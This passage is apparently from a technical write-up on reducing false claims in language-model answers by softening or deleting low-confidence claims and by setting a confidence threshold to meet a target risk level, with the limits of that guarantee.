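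Softening depends on the confidence scores as much as deletion does, so a false claim stays as it is if the model is confident in it. Goren and colleagues compared several scores, including word probabilities and the probability of "True", and stated confidence gave the best results. The extra steps take about as long as having the model reason for longer before it answers.

An operator can also set the threshold to meet a target level of risk. For each claim in a set of labelled examples, a program finds the lowest threshold at which the selected version is correct, then sets the overall threshold from these values, much as conformal factuality does. In repeated tests, the actual risk was usually close to the target. But the target limits the share of false claims, which is weaker than limiting the share of answers with any error. With a target of 10%, an answer with 20 claims could still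 contain two false ones on average.
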